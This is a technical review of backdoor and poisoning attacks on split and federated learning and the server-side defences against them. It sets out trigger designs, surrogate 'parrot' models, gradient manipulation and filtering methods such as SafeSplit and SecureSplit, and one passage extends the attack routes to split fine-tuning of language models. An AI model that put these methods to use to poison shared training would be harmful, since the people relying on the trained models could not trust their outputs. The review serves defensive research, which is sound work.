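Wan, Ning and colleagues (2023) tested the two routes separately and together in *MISA*. Their attack uses no trigger and is designed only to lower accuracy. One hundred clients, 20 of them malicious, trained a network with five convolutional layers on CIFAR-10. The clients ran the layers up to the third convolution.

For the embedding route, the attackers replaced each embedding with a mixture of 5% of itself and 95% of the average embedding for its class, then subtracted 1.5 standard deviations. For the client-model route, they moved their uploads as far from the honest models as they could without making them stand out more than the most unusual honest model. This limit rules out a tenfold scaling like the one described above.

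| Aggregation rule | Accuracy without attack | Drop, embeddings only | Drop, client models only | Drop, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum (keeps the model closest to its neighbours) | 52.1% | 5.9 | 4.8 | 15.2 |
| Trimmed mean (discards extreme values) | 73.8% | 4.6 | 30.0 | 33.0 |
| Median | 72.8% | 5.6 | 22.7 | 37.9 |

The drops are in percentage points. With the trimmed mean and the median, most of the damage came through the client models. With Krum and the median, the two routes together did more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Wan and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the two parts of the network. A backdoor attacker has to avoid such a mismatch, because it would ruin clean accuracy and reveal the attack.

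All three aggregation rules are defences against unusual uploads, so the table doesn't show what happens with plain averaging. Xie and Lyu (2025) tested plain averaging in *HealSplit* as a baseline for a defence, using MNIST and ten clients, two of them malicious. Accuracy was 96.9% without an attack, and perturbing only the embeddings didn't change it. False labels reduced it to 79.2%, and manipulating client weights reduced it to 44.7%. Perturbing the images but keeping their true labels reduced it to 10.1%, no better than guessing among ten digits.

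Some combinations are hard to interpret. Adding perturbed embeddings to false labels lowered accuracy further, to 64.8%, but adding them to manipulated weights raised it from 44.7% to 68.2%. Xie and Lyu don't explain the increase. The 44.7% figure has a reported spread of almost 20 points, so part of the increase may be due to chance.

By itself, the embedding route did little damage in Wan and colleagues' tests and none in Xie and Lyu's tests with plain averaging. It did much more damage with some defences. In Xie and Lyu's tests, perturbed embeddings reduced accuracy from 93.8% to 68.6% with the median, from 96.7% to 71.6% with Krum, and to 20.1% with SparseFed. These results are weak evidence about backdoors because the attackers only distorted their embeddings. Unlike the relay attackers, they never tried to teach the server to associate a pattern with a label.

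### False labels

The simplest attack on split federated learning is label flipping, in which malicious clients change the labels on their images but not the images. *Data Poisoning Attack by Label Flipping on SplitFed Learning* (Gajbhiye, Singh and Gupta, 2023) found that 10% malicious clients were enough to reduce accuracy drastically. According to Shabbir and colleagues, class recall on CIFAR-10 (the share of a class's images that the network recognises) fell by 12.58% with 10% malicious clients and by up to 47.31% with 50%, though they don't specify whether these are percentage points.

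Gajbhiye and colleagues also compared the two versions of the main server. When the attackers targeted particular classes, SFLV1 was more robust than SFLV2 in most tests. A malicious client has the same share of the updates in both, but SFLV2 takes a full step on that client's gradient alone. If the client comes last in the random order, no honest client corrects that step before the round ends. This might also help a backdoor, although later rounds could undo the advantage.

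In *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in SplitFed Learning*, Ismail and Shukla (2023) varied the share of malicious clients and the position of the cut. They used ten clients for MNIST and five for electrocardiograms (ECGs), which the network sorted into five types of heartbeat. Malicious clients relabelled one class as another in the targeted attack and gave all their samples the same label in the untargeted attack.

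| Data | Layers run by clients | No malicious clients | Targeted, 40% malicious | Untargeted, 40% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 of 10 | 96.5% | 91.4% | 89.9% |
| MNIST | 4 of 10 | 96.5% | 90.6% | 86.1% |
| ECG | 2 of 6 | 88.9% | 83.2% | 33.9% |
| ECG | 3 of 6 | 88.9% | 82.6% | 26.5% |

With 20% malicious clients, the targeted attack lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points in any of the four set-ups. Accuracy under attack was always lower when clients ran more layers. Wan and colleagues saw the same trend when they moved their cut from the first convolution to the fourth. Ismail and Shukla argue that extra client layers give the attacker more room. This fits the algebra above, since the attacker's uploads then cover more of the network. Their own evidence for it is weak, because they tested only two cuts per data set and the differences for the targeted attack were less than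 a point.

It is also unclear which labels the targeted attack changed. The text describes changing the labels of one class only, but the pseudocode also changes every other label to that of the source class. The results for individual digits suggest widespread errors. In one MNIST set-up, the attack barely affected the recognition of ones, but only 61% of the images that the network classified as ones were ones, compared with 98% without an attack. *Scientific Reports* published a version of the study in 2025 as *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in Split Federated Learning*.

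*Evaluating Security and Robustness for Split Federated Learning Against Poisoning Attacks* (2024) tested false labels, altered data, altered client weights, altered embeddings and combinations of these on four data sets. Most of the attacks either disrupted networks that had finished learning or continued to reduce accuracy after the attackers had stopped. The number of clients, the embedding size and how the network was split all affected robustness.

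### From lower accuracy to a backdoor

These experiments measure damage to ordinary predictions, which a backdoor attacker wants to avoid. Their results can't serve as estimates of attack success, and could lead readers to overestimate or underestimate it.

A drop of only 1.5 points with 20% malicious clients doesn't show that averaging would also suppress a backdoor. Those clients flipped labels, which contradicts the honest clients' data, whereas the backdoor's red rectangle doesn't appear in that data. In the relay experiments, the rectangle was much more effective than swapping the labels of two classes.

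A large loss of accuracy is not evidence of a backdoor, because an attack can cut accuracy by 38 points without giving anyone control over the network's answers. Wan and colleagues, Ismail and Shukla, and Xie and Lyu used no trigger, so they measured no attack success rate.

Shabbir and colleagues' 2025 survey classifies its client attacks on split federated learning as poisoning, and the backdoor attacks it describes are on other forms of split learning. Two defence papers from 2026, *ProtoGuard-SL* and one by Dou and colleagues, take all their examples of earlier backdoors from vertical split learning, which doesn't average client models. None of these works reports a backdoor success rate for split federated learning at any cut layer or share of malicious clients, though such an experiment may well exist elsewhere.

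Language models are another gap in the evidence. Clients can fine-tune a large language model in split form and average the small part they train, which gives an attacker the same two routes. The accuracy figures above come from image and heartbeat data, so they are a poor guide to how well a trigger phrase would work in such a system.

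## Does it reach client models that are never shared?

In split federated learning, averaging passes part of the attacker's client model to every victim. When client models are private, victims receive none of it, so the backdoor has to work through the victim's own layers, which may encode the trigger quite differently. Tajalli and colleagues came close to testing this, but their attacker was the server.

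### A surrogate client beside honest ones

In their main attack, the malicious server secretly runs a surrogate client on its own data. The surrogate client has the same architecture as the honest clients' model but starts from different random weights, because the server can't see theirs. Half of its training images carry the trigger. For every batch from an honest client, the server also processes one from the surrogate client, and it trains on the combined loss

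$$L = \alpha L_{\text{client}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{surrogate}}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.04$, the surrogate client's loss counts 24 times as much as the honest client's.

Tajalli and colleagues hoped that the gradient of this loss would also plant the backdoor in the honest client's layers. The formula makes this unlikely. The surrogate client's loss doesn't depend on the honest client's embedding $z$, so

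$$\nabla_z L = \alpha\, \nabla_z L_{\text{client}}.$$

The honest client receives its ordinary gradient scaled down, and Adam, the optimiser in these experiments, largely cancels the scaling. The surrogate client can therefore influence the honest client only by changing the server model. A malicious client can also do so only in this way, so the experiment is more relevant to malicious clients than its server-side framing suggests.

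The conditions favoured the attacker. The trigger was an 8×8 block of random pixels, about 8% of an MNIST image. The server had as many images as each honest client, drawn from the same distribution. Poisoned images made up 25% of all data with one honest client and 6.25% with seven. In early tests with a 4×4 trigger, the attack succeeded at most 30% of the time, even on MNIST.

The researchers tried three networks, three cut layers, five values of $\alpha$, and one, three, five or seven honest clients. For each network and data set, the table gives the highest attack success rate among the 60 combinations of cut layer, $\alpha$ and number of honest clients.

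| Network | MNIST | FMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Over 90% | 73.5% | High in some runs with one honest client |
| StripNet | 100% | 78.6%, with one honest client | 78.7% |
| ResNet9 | About 60% | 40–50% | Failed |

These figures overstate the attack's success because they are the best of many runs, all of which used the same random seed. In most other settings, the attack failed on FMNIST and CIFAR-10. Tajalli and colleagues conclude that split learning is highly resistant to this kind of attack.

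On MNIST, LeNet and StripNet were vulnerable at the first two cut layers but much less so at the third. In both networks, the second cut adds only a pooling or normalisation layer to the client model, while the third adds another convolution. The trigger therefore often worked through one separately trained convolution, but much less often through two.

The trigger's position may explain why one convolution wasn't enough to stop it. Digit images are mostly black near the top, so a block of random pixels there will cause unusual activity near the top of the embedding through almost any set of filters. Clothing images and photographs usually have something there already.

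Further tests fit this explanation. Handwritten letters were about as vulnerable as digits, while clothing images resisted the attack even with only five classes. Reducing the MNIST training set to 10,000 images made no difference.

The honest clients in these experiments shared one client model, which each passed on to the next. The only other client model was the surrogate's, so the results show how well a trigger transfers between those two. If each client had a private model, the attack's success could vary from victim to victim. The server model would also have to handle several encodings at once, and it is hard to predict how this would affect the trigger.

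### The autoencoder attack

Tajalli and colleagues also tried to turn honest clients' clean embeddings into triggered ones. The server first trained two complete copies of the network on its own data, one with clean images and one with triggered images. It then trained an autoencoder to convert the clean copy's embeddings into the matching ones from the triggered copy. During the real training, the server passed half of the honest clients' embeddings through this autoencoder.

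The attack success rate was close to zero in most settings and at best about chance. The researchers suspect that the network learned something other than the intended trigger from the autoencoder's output. This seems plausible, because the autoencoder learned from two networks with their own encodings, and neither had to match the honest clients' encoding.

### A surrogate that imitates the victim

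Xi, Peng and Tang, in *IBAS*, a paper from the AAAI conference of 2025, obtained much higher success rates by first making the surrogate client imitate the honest one. Their attack has three steps:

1. The honest client and the server train normally for ten passes through the data. After each pass, the server freezes its own model and trains the surrogate client, which they call a parrot model, on clean public images.
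2. The server adds the trigger to public images and computes their embeddings with the parrot model.
3. In every later batch of 32, the server replaces one of the honest client's embeddings with a triggered one and changes its label to the target label. It sends the resulting gradients to the client.

Freezing the server model helps align the two client models. The parrot model can only classify images correctly if it encodes information where the server model has already been trained to use it, which is also where the honest client's model encodes it.

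The researchers compared their attack with those of Tajalli and colleagues on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the attack success rate, followed by clean accuracy in brackets. Without an attack, clean accuracy was 87.2%.

| Trigger | Surrogate client | Autoencoder | Parrot model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 11.9% (80.4%) | 92.4% (10.5%) | 96.9% (86.2%) |
| Wave pattern | 17.6% (81.7%) | 56.3% (11.1%) | 98.6% (86.3%) |
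| Blended image | 14.6% (80.8%) | 45.0% (12.4%) | 84.3% (85.1%) |
| Slight warping | 2.6% (65.3%) | 80.3% (12.9%) | 77.9% (84.2%) |

The autoencoder's success rates don't show a working backdoor, since clean accuracy was close to chance. A network that gives every image the target label would have 100% attack success and 10% clean accuracy. The original experiments failed in the opposite way, with good clean accuracy and almost no attack success.

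Xi and colleagues used 10,000 public images by default but report success rates of nearly 90% with only 2,000. The higher rate can't apply to all four triggers, because two of them stayed below 85% with all 10,000. The paper also gives the patch's success rate as 96.92% in two tables and 86.92% in another, apparently for the same setting.

The patch's success depends on how well the parrot model imitates the client's model. When the honest client had three convolutional layers and the parrot model only one, the patch succeeded 14.1% of the time. A two-layer parrot model raised the rate to 94.3%. A server that doesn't know the client's architecture can train parrot models of increasing depth until their loss stops falling.

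### Could a malicious client do the same?

Xi and colleagues attribute their success to gradients that guide the honest client's layers towards the backdoor. A malicious client can't choose the gradients that other clients receive, replace their embeddings or labels, or freeze the server model while training an imitation.

The attacks also differ in their training data, which may matter more. The parrot model learns only from clean images, while the surrogate client of Tajalli and colleagues also trained on triggered ones. That client and the server could develop an encoding of the trigger that the honest client didn't share.

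In the linear example, a surrogate client that trains on triggered images can increase its own $w$, which makes transfer harder for the same reason as with an auxiliary model. The parrot model's $w$ stays close to its value after clean training, so the server has to become sensitive to a fainter signal, which the victim is more likely to produce too. The gradients for the replaced embeddings don't help transfer here, because the honest client applies them to clean images, which can't change its $w$.

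If this explanation is right, a malicious client could copy much of the attack. It would train honestly at first, then freeze its own client model and start sending triggered embeddings with the target label. It would still need control over its labels or its loss. To measure how much the manipulated gradients contribute, the server could poison its own training but return honest gradients to the victim. Xi and colleagues don't report this experiment.

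*Dullahan* (Pu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) provides some support for this explanation because its malicious server doesn't manipulate gradients. It follows the U-shaped protocol honestly and changes the server model only after training.

The server first trains a surrogate client on its own images, about a tenth as many as the client has, until a discriminator has difficulty telling the surrogate's embeddings from real ones. SFI also used a discriminator, but to change the honest clients' layers. The server then adds a 4×4 white patch to its images and finds the 50 embedding elements that change most. It replaces these elements with their average triggered values in embeddings it recorded during training. Finally, it trains the server model to produce an output typical of the target class for the altered embeddings and the same output as before for the unaltered ones.

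The attack succeeded between 75.4% and 100% of the time on MNIST, FMNIST and CIFAR-10 with three networks, even though the real client's layers never learn the trigger. Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.2 percentage points. The surrogate didn't have to match the client model closely. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet50, replacing the client model with the surrogate reduced clean accuracy from 81.3% to 55.5%, but the backdoor still worked through the real client model 75.4% of the time. When the server didn't know the client's architecture, the attack still succeeded on CIFAR-10 around 70% of the time with ResNet50 and 75% with ResNeXt50.

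A trigger can therefore transfer between separately trained client models, at least when the attacker can study the victim's embeddings and edit the server's weights. A malicious client can do neither, so it would have to produce the same response in the server model through ordinary training, while honest clients kept changing that model.

### Private layers in federated learning

Research on personalised federated learning gives more direct evidence about malicious clients. Here, each client adapts the shared network to its own data and, in some versions, keeps certain layers private.

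*Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning* (Qin, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested six such methods. In its CIFAR-10 experiments, one client in 100 was malicious. That client took part in every tenth round and put a trigger on half of its images, or about 0.55% of all the data. When clients shared the whole ResNet-18, a trigger that blended a faint cartoon figure into the image succeeded 97.5% of the time. When clients kept the final classification layer private, that trigger's success rate fell below 20%, and the rates for other triggers fell below 10%.

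The backdoor had still reached the shared layers, which mapped most triggered images to a single cluster. But the victims' classification layers had never learned to associate that cluster with the target label.

A backdoor seems to work less well through a private layer that never contained the attacker's contribution. Qin and colleagues took a fully shared ResNet-18 on which a patch trigger succeeded 89.2% of the time. Retraining its classification layer on clean data left the rate at 90.1%, but retraining that layer from random weights reduced it to 39.3%. On a smaller network, retraining from random weights reduced the rate from 76.5% to 6.4%. In split learning, Tajalli and colleagues reduced the success rate from 100% to 57.4% by retraining only the last layer of a backdoored network on clean digits.

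However, an attacker can adapt to private classification layers. In *BapFL*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested 50 clients, two of them malicious, that shared only the earlier layers. On MNIST, ordinary poisoning succeeded 14.4% of the time, while their attack succeeded 94.2% of the time. Their attack's success rate was 80.9% on FMNIST and 58.9% on CIFAR-10.

The malicious client trains its own classification layer only on clean images and uses triggered images only to change the shared layers. Since its classifier can't adapt to the trigger, the shared layers have to make triggered images resemble the target class. The attacker also adds random noise $\epsilon$ to its classifier, as a substitute for the classifiers of clients it can't see. If $\omega$ denotes the shared layers and $\psi_a$ the attacker's classifier, the attack minimises the average poisoned loss

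$$\min_{\omega}\; \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[L_{\text{poison}}(\omega,\ \psi_a + \epsilon)\big].$$

Without the noise, the attack still succeeded 78.5% of the time on MNIST, so most of the gain came from keeping the attacker's private layer clean. The parrot model likewise learned only from clean images.

The backdoor reached victims less often when clients' data differed. On MNIST, its success rate was almost 100% when clients had similar mixes of classes but 46.8% when the mixes were very uneven. Sharing fewer layers also protected the victims, although sharing too few reduced clean accuracy considerably. *FL-PLAS* (2025) proposes averaging only some layers as a defence against backdoors.

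### Using what every client learns

Lyu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Lurking in the shadows*, change the trigger itself. Their attack first searches for a pattern that the current network already tends to classify as the target label. It then adjusts the pattern $\Delta$ to minimise

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(\tau_\Delta(x)),\, y_t\big) - \nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big)\big\|,$$

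where $\tau_\Delta(x)$ is the image with the pattern added. If the two gradients are similar, an honest client that trains on clean images also strengthens the backdoor, or at least doesn't erase it.

Lyu and colleagues report high attack success rates against ten personalised methods, including two that keep layers private. For comparison, a standard attack on FMNIST succeeded 29.1% of the time with private classification layers, against about 10% without an attack. The optimised trigger was a large 10×10 square in the centre of a 28×28 image. A trigger like this needs a baseline measured on a clean network, because it may cause misclassification without a backdoor.

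*BAPFL* (2025) uses a similar idea, though it is a different attack from the one by Ye and colleagues despite its name. It targets federated learning in which clients share prototypes, the average embeddings of each class. The attacker optimises one trigger for each target label so that triggered images have embeddings close to that label's shared prototype.

### Private last layers are easier to get through

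These results don't carry over directly to split learning with private client models, because the private layers are at the other end of the network. Suppose that, in the linear example, clients share the first layer but each has its own final weight $k$. The attacker trains the shared layer to output

$$z = u + 3v,$$

and each client computes the score $kz$. A client with good clean accuracy must have $k > 0$. For a triggered input with $u = -1$, the shared layer outputs $+2$, so the score is positive and the backdoor works for every such client. Clean training thus gives victims' last layers exactly the property the attacker needs. With private first layers, clean training says nothing about $w$, the weight on the trigger.

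The 94.2% success rate with private classifiers therefore probably overstates how well a similar attack would work against private client models. An attacker could add noise to its own client model to imitate other clients, but small changes to one set of weights won't reproduce models that encode information in entirely different places. Ye and colleagues considered simulating other clients with completely random classifiers and found that this made the attack slow and unstable.

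An optimised trigger seems more promising, because every accurate client model has to pass on the features that distinguish the target class. If the target label is "bird", a pattern that resembles feathers should survive more client models than an arbitrary rectangle. Honest clients' images would also support the link between feathers and birds, whereas their striped cars contradicted the link between stripes and birds. In the linear example, such a trigger changes $u$ instead of $v$. But in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, the victims shared their early filters with the attacker, so the results don't measure how well an optimised trigger works through separately trained filters.

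The closest evidence about early layers comes from keeping batch normalisation layers private. Batch normalisation layers occur throughout a network and standardise each feature, then apply a learned scale and shift. Qin and colleagues found that keeping these layers private reduced attack success on ResNet-18 to below 20% when clients had different mixes of classes, but gave no protection when the mixes were the same. The learned scales and shifts seemed to matter most, since success rose to 90% when only the standardising statistics were kept private.

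Ye and colleagues found that private batch normalisation gave almost no protection, even when the data were uneven. Against Lyu and colleagues' standard attack, it protected no better than sharing the whole network and fine-tuning it. Attack intensity may explain part of the disagreement. Malicious clients supplied two of the five updates in every round of Ye and colleagues' experiments, but only one in 100 in Qin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments.

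Keeping the whole client model private could block backdoors more effectively than keeping only batch normalisation private. Private batch normalisation only rescales and shifts the output of filters that all clients share. Fully private models that start from different random weights can have different filters, even when the clients' data are alike. If the clients all start from the same pre-trained network, their models may stay similar enough for a trigger to transfer.

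In U-shaped split learning, clients can keep the tail private as well as the head. Making triggered images resemble the target class helps the backdoor work through a private tail, but the trigger still has to pass through the head.

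## Can the server detect the backdoor or undo it?

The server takes part in every client's training, so it is the natural place for a defence. In a relay, it can compare its weights before and after each client's turn. In vertical split learning, it can use the embeddings and labels to look for individual poisoned samples.

### Why federated defences fit a relay badly

Many defences in federated learning compare the clients' models with one another. All clients start a round from the same model and return their versions together, so the server can discard the ones that differ most before it averages the rest. Rieger and colleagues give three reasons why this approach doesn't carry over to relay training.

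The server has no data, so it can't look for doctored images. In the U-shaped form, it also can't run the whole network. It has to judge each client by how that client changes the server model.

These changes are also hard to compare because each client starts from a different base model, so even two clients with identical data would produce different changes. An honest client that trains just after a malicious one might make an unusually large change because it is repairing the damage.

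The third reason is that later clients build on the work of earlier ones. If the server waits until the end of a ten-client round and then finds that the third client was malicious, it also has to discard the seven turns that followed. Repeating the round without that client doesn't guarantee a clean result, because another malicious client that behaved honestly the first time may attack in the repeat. A method that always rejects the most unusual model would also reject one in every repeat, even without an attack, so training would never get past that round.

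### How SafeSplit works

SafeSplit, the defence that Rieger and colleagues designed for relays, therefore runs after every turn, before the next client starts. With $N$ clients, it works as follows:

1. The server stores the last $N$ versions of the server model, the newest being $B_t$.
2. For each version, it takes the change since the previous one and applies the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an array of numbers as a sum of waves. It keeps only the low frequencies, which describe the broad pattern of the change: $S_t = \text{DCT}_{\text{low}}(B_t - B_{t-1})$.
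3. The frequency score of a version is the sum of the distances $\lVert S_t - S_i\rVert$ to the $N/2+1$ closest versions.
4. For the rotation score, the server treats all its weights as one long vector and measures the angle between versions,
$$\theta_t = \arccos\frac{B_t\cdot B_{t-1}}{\lVert B_t\rVert\,\lVert B_{t-1}\rVert}.$$
The score is the change in this angle from one turn to the next, divided by $2\pi$.
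5. A version passes if it is among the $N/2+1$ lowest on both scores.
6. If the newest version passes, training continues from it. Otherwise the server goes back to the latest version that does pass, and the next client starts from the head and tail that belong to it.

Clients sign their heads and tails and pass them on with the earlier versions, so the server can order a rollback without seeing the clients' layers.

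The frequency score relies on earlier findings that low frequencies change most while a network is learning something new. Honest clients mostly refine what the network already does, but a malicious client has to teach it something that contradicts the honest clients' data. The angle adds information about the direction of training and doesn't depend on the scale of the weights.

Suppose there are four clients ($N = 4$) and the low frequencies of each update reduce to a single number. Three honest clients, A, B and C, have values of 1.0, 1.2 and 0.9, and a malicious client D, who trained last, has 4.0. Each version is compared with the three closest, including itself, which gives frequency scores of 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 5.8, so D fails. If C also passes on rotation, training returns to C's version. But the rotation score also has to exclude one of the four. If it excludes C, training returns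 to B's version, which discards C's honest update as well as D's malicious one.

For an even number of clients, two lists of $N/2+1$ versions always share at least two, so the server can find one to return to. But honest versions fail too. With ten clients, at most six of the ten stored versions can pass, even if eight are honest. Rieger and colleagues write that honest versions fall outside the majority only occasionally. This could be true if new updates tend to be smaller than old ones and therefore score lower when the server first checks them, but the paper doesn't report how many honest turns SafeSplit discarded.

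The history also limits what the server can undo. If a poisoned version passes the server's check, the next clients build on it, and after nine more turns all ten stored versions descend from it. The server then has no clean version to restore, and only further honest training might weaken the backdoor.

### Results with SafeSplit

The table covers the attacks that succeeded between 30% and 100% of the time without a defence. The last column compares clean accuracy with that of the attacked, undefended network.

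| Data set | Trigger | Attack success rate with SafeSplit | Clean accuracy with SafeSplit | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Rectangle | 0.3% | 66.4% | −0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Striped background | 0.0% | 62.7% | −3.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Rectangle | 0.1% | 76.5% | −0.3 |
| MNIST | Rectangle | 0.0% | 98.8% | +0.1 |
| FMNIST | Rectangle | 3.4% | 84.6% | +1.6 |
| GTSRB | Rectangle | 0.6% | 63.7% | +5.7 |

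The highest attack success rate is 3.4%, which could consist entirely of ordinary mistakes. The 0.3% rate on CIFAR-10 is harder to explain, because the benign model in the paper's appendix scored 10.5% with the same rectangle and target label, and removing a backdoor should not lower the rate far below that. The baseline may vary widely between training runs.

Under the semantic attack on CIFAR-10, SafeSplit lowered clean accuracy from 66.6% to 62.7%. Without an attack, it lowered accuracy from 69.3% to 66.6% after 50 rounds, a drop Rieger and colleagues don't consider significant. On VGG11, clean accuracy was 43.0% with SafeSplit and 49.7% without it. But the defence can raise clean accuracy when the attack greatly reduces it. When malicious clients poisoned all their data, clean accuracy was 64.5% with SafeSplit and 51.0% without it.

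The semantic attack's success rate stayed at 0% with 5 to 30 clients, with 10% to 40% of clients malicious, with ResNet-18 cut at three points, and with all four networks. Attackers who knew the detector and adapted to it also failed. The class-swapping attack's success rate fell to 3.8%, about the same as for a clean network.

Rieger and colleagues also found that the gap between honest and malicious scores narrows as the network approaches its final accuracy, so they recommend stopping training at that point. An operator who trains indefinitely, for example because new data keep arriving, can't follow this advice.

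The running time of each SafeSplit check grows linearly with the number of clients. Since the check runs before every turn, the time it adds per round grows roughly with the square of that number. The server could shorten this by processing the stored versions in parallel, which the researchers' code didn't do.

### Krum, FreqFed and noise

Rieger and colleagues compared SafeSplit with three defences from federated learning, which they adapted to the relay and tested on CIFAR-10. Each client drew 60% of its images from all classes.

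Krum can select an old update, and the server then loses all the training done since. FreqFed also uses low frequencies, but it separates honest from malicious updates by clustering. Rieger and colleagues gave it SafeSplit's ability to go back to earlier versions. With differential privacy, the server limits the size of each update and adds random noise, without comparing clients.

Krum, FreqFed and differential privacy all failed to stop the backdoor, while SafeSplit reduced its success rate to 0%. Krum and FreqFed kept clean accuracy at a comparable level, but differential privacy did not.

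Designers of a defence usually have little reason to get the best out of its rivals, but three of SafeSplit's designers had also worked on FreqFed, so poor adaptation is a less likely explanation for FreqFed's failure. The FreqFed result is also the most informative of the three because both defences used low frequencies and could return to an earlier version. SafeSplit's advantage must therefore come from the rotation score, the majority rule or both.

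### Inspecting embeddings in vertical split learning

A server in vertical split learning can't simply expel a malicious client, because it needs an embedding from every client for each prediction. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* that removing a client usually means rebuilding the whole system. Defences therefore tend to remove poisoned samples from training or clean embeddings before the server uses them.

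SecureSplit, published by Dou and colleagues in January 2026, removes samples. In each training round, the server combines the clients' embeddings for each sample into one vector, then processes the vectors in two stages.

The first stage makes poisoned samples easier to separate. UMAP compresses each vector to two numbers, keeping neighbouring samples close together where possible. A polynomial transformation then combines these numbers in nonlinear ways to produce a vector of the original size, which amplifies small differences.

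The second stage is the filter. The server takes the median of every coordinate to find a central point $\Lambda$, and then finds the smallest radius $R$ around it that contains at least half of the samples. Since this alone could discard nearly half of the data, the server enlarges the radius to

$$R_{\text{adp}} = \left(1+\frac{1}{\alpha+\sigma}\right)R,$$

where $\sigma$ is the variance of the transformed embeddings and $\alpha$ is normally 1.5. Samples outside this radius are dropped. Poisoned samples tend to increase the variance, so the server enlarges the radius less when they are present. If $\sigma$ is close to zero, the radius grows by 67%. At $\sigma = 3.5$, it grows by only 20%.

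Dou and colleagues tested SecureSplit with four clients, one of which was malicious and poisoned 1% of all data. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10. Multi-Krum is a version of Krum that keeps several candidates. VFLIP, a defence from 2024, cleans suspicious embeddings using a network trained to fill in missing parts of its input.

| Attack | No defence | Multi-Krum | VFLIP | SecureSplit |
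|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive trigger (VILLAIN) | 76% | 48% | 17% | 6% |
| Fixed pattern replacing the embedding | 72% | 65% | 9% | 5% |
| BadVFL (Naseri and colleagues) | 47% | 34% | 13% | 4% |
| Replacement vector (He and colleagues) | 72% | 58% | 9% | 7% |
| Attack designed against SecureSplit | 79% | 55% | 15% | 8% |

On MNIST, CINIC-10 and ImageNette, no attack succeeded more than 9% of the time against SecureSplit. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 83% and 87% with the defence, equal to or slightly higher than without one. With three malicious clients out of eight, attacks succeeded at most 7% of the time, except for the one designed against SecureSplit, which reached 14%.

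The additive trigger may have been unusually easy to find. These tests used a strength of 4, while Bai and colleagues normally used 0.4 in the original attack. If the two papers measure strength in the same way, the trigger moved each affected element by about four standard deviations, far outside its ordinary range. However, SecureSplit also kept the attack's success rate below 10% at a strength of 0.5.

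The transformation seems to account for most of the defence's effect. When Dou and colleagues skipped it and kept only the half of the samples closest to the centre, the attacks still succeeded 45% to 67% of the time. With the transformation, the same rule reduced success to 4% or less, though clean accuracy was only 79% to 82%. Enlarging the radius thus recovers some accuracy but slightly raises the attack success rate.

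Some of the comparisons look noisy. On ImageNette, the BadVFL attack succeeded 43% of the time without a defence but 65% of the time when the server filtered samples with HDBSCAN, a clustering method. It would be strange for a filter to help an attack this much, and variation between training runs is at least as likely to explain the difference.

### One centre for each class

SecureSplit compares every sample with a single central point. But clean embeddings from ten classes form several groups, so an ordinary sample can be far from that point. *ProtoGuard-SL*, from April 2026, uses the labels to avoid this. The server computes a typical embedding for each class, called a prototype, by taking the median of every coordinate. It then measures each sample's similarity to all the prototypes and ranks the sample by how far these similarities are from what is typical for its class. An ordinary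 bird, for example, might be very similar to the bird prototype, somewhat similar to the aeroplane prototype and unlike the truck prototype.

In tests on CIFAR-10, photographs of house numbers and bank customer records, the method reduced the attacks' success rate from 89–95% to 3–8%, compared with 27–39% for VFLIP. The tests used three attacks (the additive trigger, the replacement vector and BadVFL), again with one malicious client out of four.

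By default, the filter discards roughly half of every class, whether or not there is an attack, because it keeps a sample only if at least about half of its class is further from the typical pattern. Clean accuracy still matched or exceeded that of the undefended network in every test. The paper doesn't explain how the network did so well with half the data.

If the 5% poison rate refers to all data and the attacker poisons only samples with the target label, half of the CIFAR-10 target class is poisoned. The median of that class is then unreliable, because the poisoned samples can pull it away from the clean ones. A single centre for all classes has an advantage because 95% of all samples are still clean.

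ProtoGuard-SL shares an author with SecureSplit, but the paper doesn't compare the two methods. It also leaves out SafeSplit because the settings are incompatible.

### SafeSplit and SecureSplit in the same relay

Dou and colleagues tested SafeSplit. They adapted SecureSplit to a U-shaped relay with ten clients, two of them malicious, and used the attack from Rieger and colleagues. The table shows attack success rates.

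| Data set | No defence | SafeSplit | SecureSplit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94% | 32% | 4% |
| MNIST | 92% | 23% | 5% |
| CINIC-10 | 87% | 27% | 8% |
| ImageNette | 72% | 15% | 6% |

In the retest, SafeSplit reduced the backdoor's success rate considerably but left it well above the near-zero rates in the original paper. On MNIST the rate was 23%, whereas Rieger and colleagues had reported 0.0%. Ordinary mistakes can't explain the 23%, because the network classified 97% of clean digits correctly and the backdoor succeeded only 5% of the time under the other defence.

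This evidence comes from another group, but one with a competing defence. Dou and colleagues don't report which trigger they used in this comparison or how much of their data the malicious clients poisoned. SafeSplit can also be implemented in different ways, because the original paper's text describes measuring the angle between consecutive versions of the server model, while its pseudocode compares all pairs of stored versions. A retest with the original code, by a group without its own defence, would help settle the disagreement.

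SecureSplit's result in the relay is also unexplained. The filter relies on most samples being clean, but in a relay all the embeddings in a batch come from one client. The standard relay attack poisons 75% of the samples in a malicious client's batches, so the filter should treat poisoned samples as normal and discard clean ones. Pooling the embeddings of all ten clients would lower the poison rate to 15%, but they would come from different versions of the client model. Dou and colleagues don't specify how they handled this.

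### Honest majorities and honest servers

SafeSplit assumes that most clients are honest, so it allows at most four malicious clients out of ten, however much of their own data they poison. SecureSplit's assumption is about samples rather than clients, and it was tested with up to 10% of all data poisoned. For CIFAR-10, that is as many samples as one of the ten classes contains.

The clients in an honest majority also have to be reasonably similar. Otherwise, the server could discard the contribution of a hospital with rare cases in every round. SafeSplit reduces this risk by never banning a client permanently, but it may still repeatedly reject a client that is always unusual.

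All these defences run on the server, so they can't protect clients if the server itself is malicious. Rieger and colleagues argue that a server's operator has a reputation to lose and is easier to hold accountable than an anonymous phone user. But even an honest operator may try to learn about clients' data, and an embedding can reveal enough to reconstruct a client's input. Clients have to accept that risk if the server is to inspect their embeddings for triggers.

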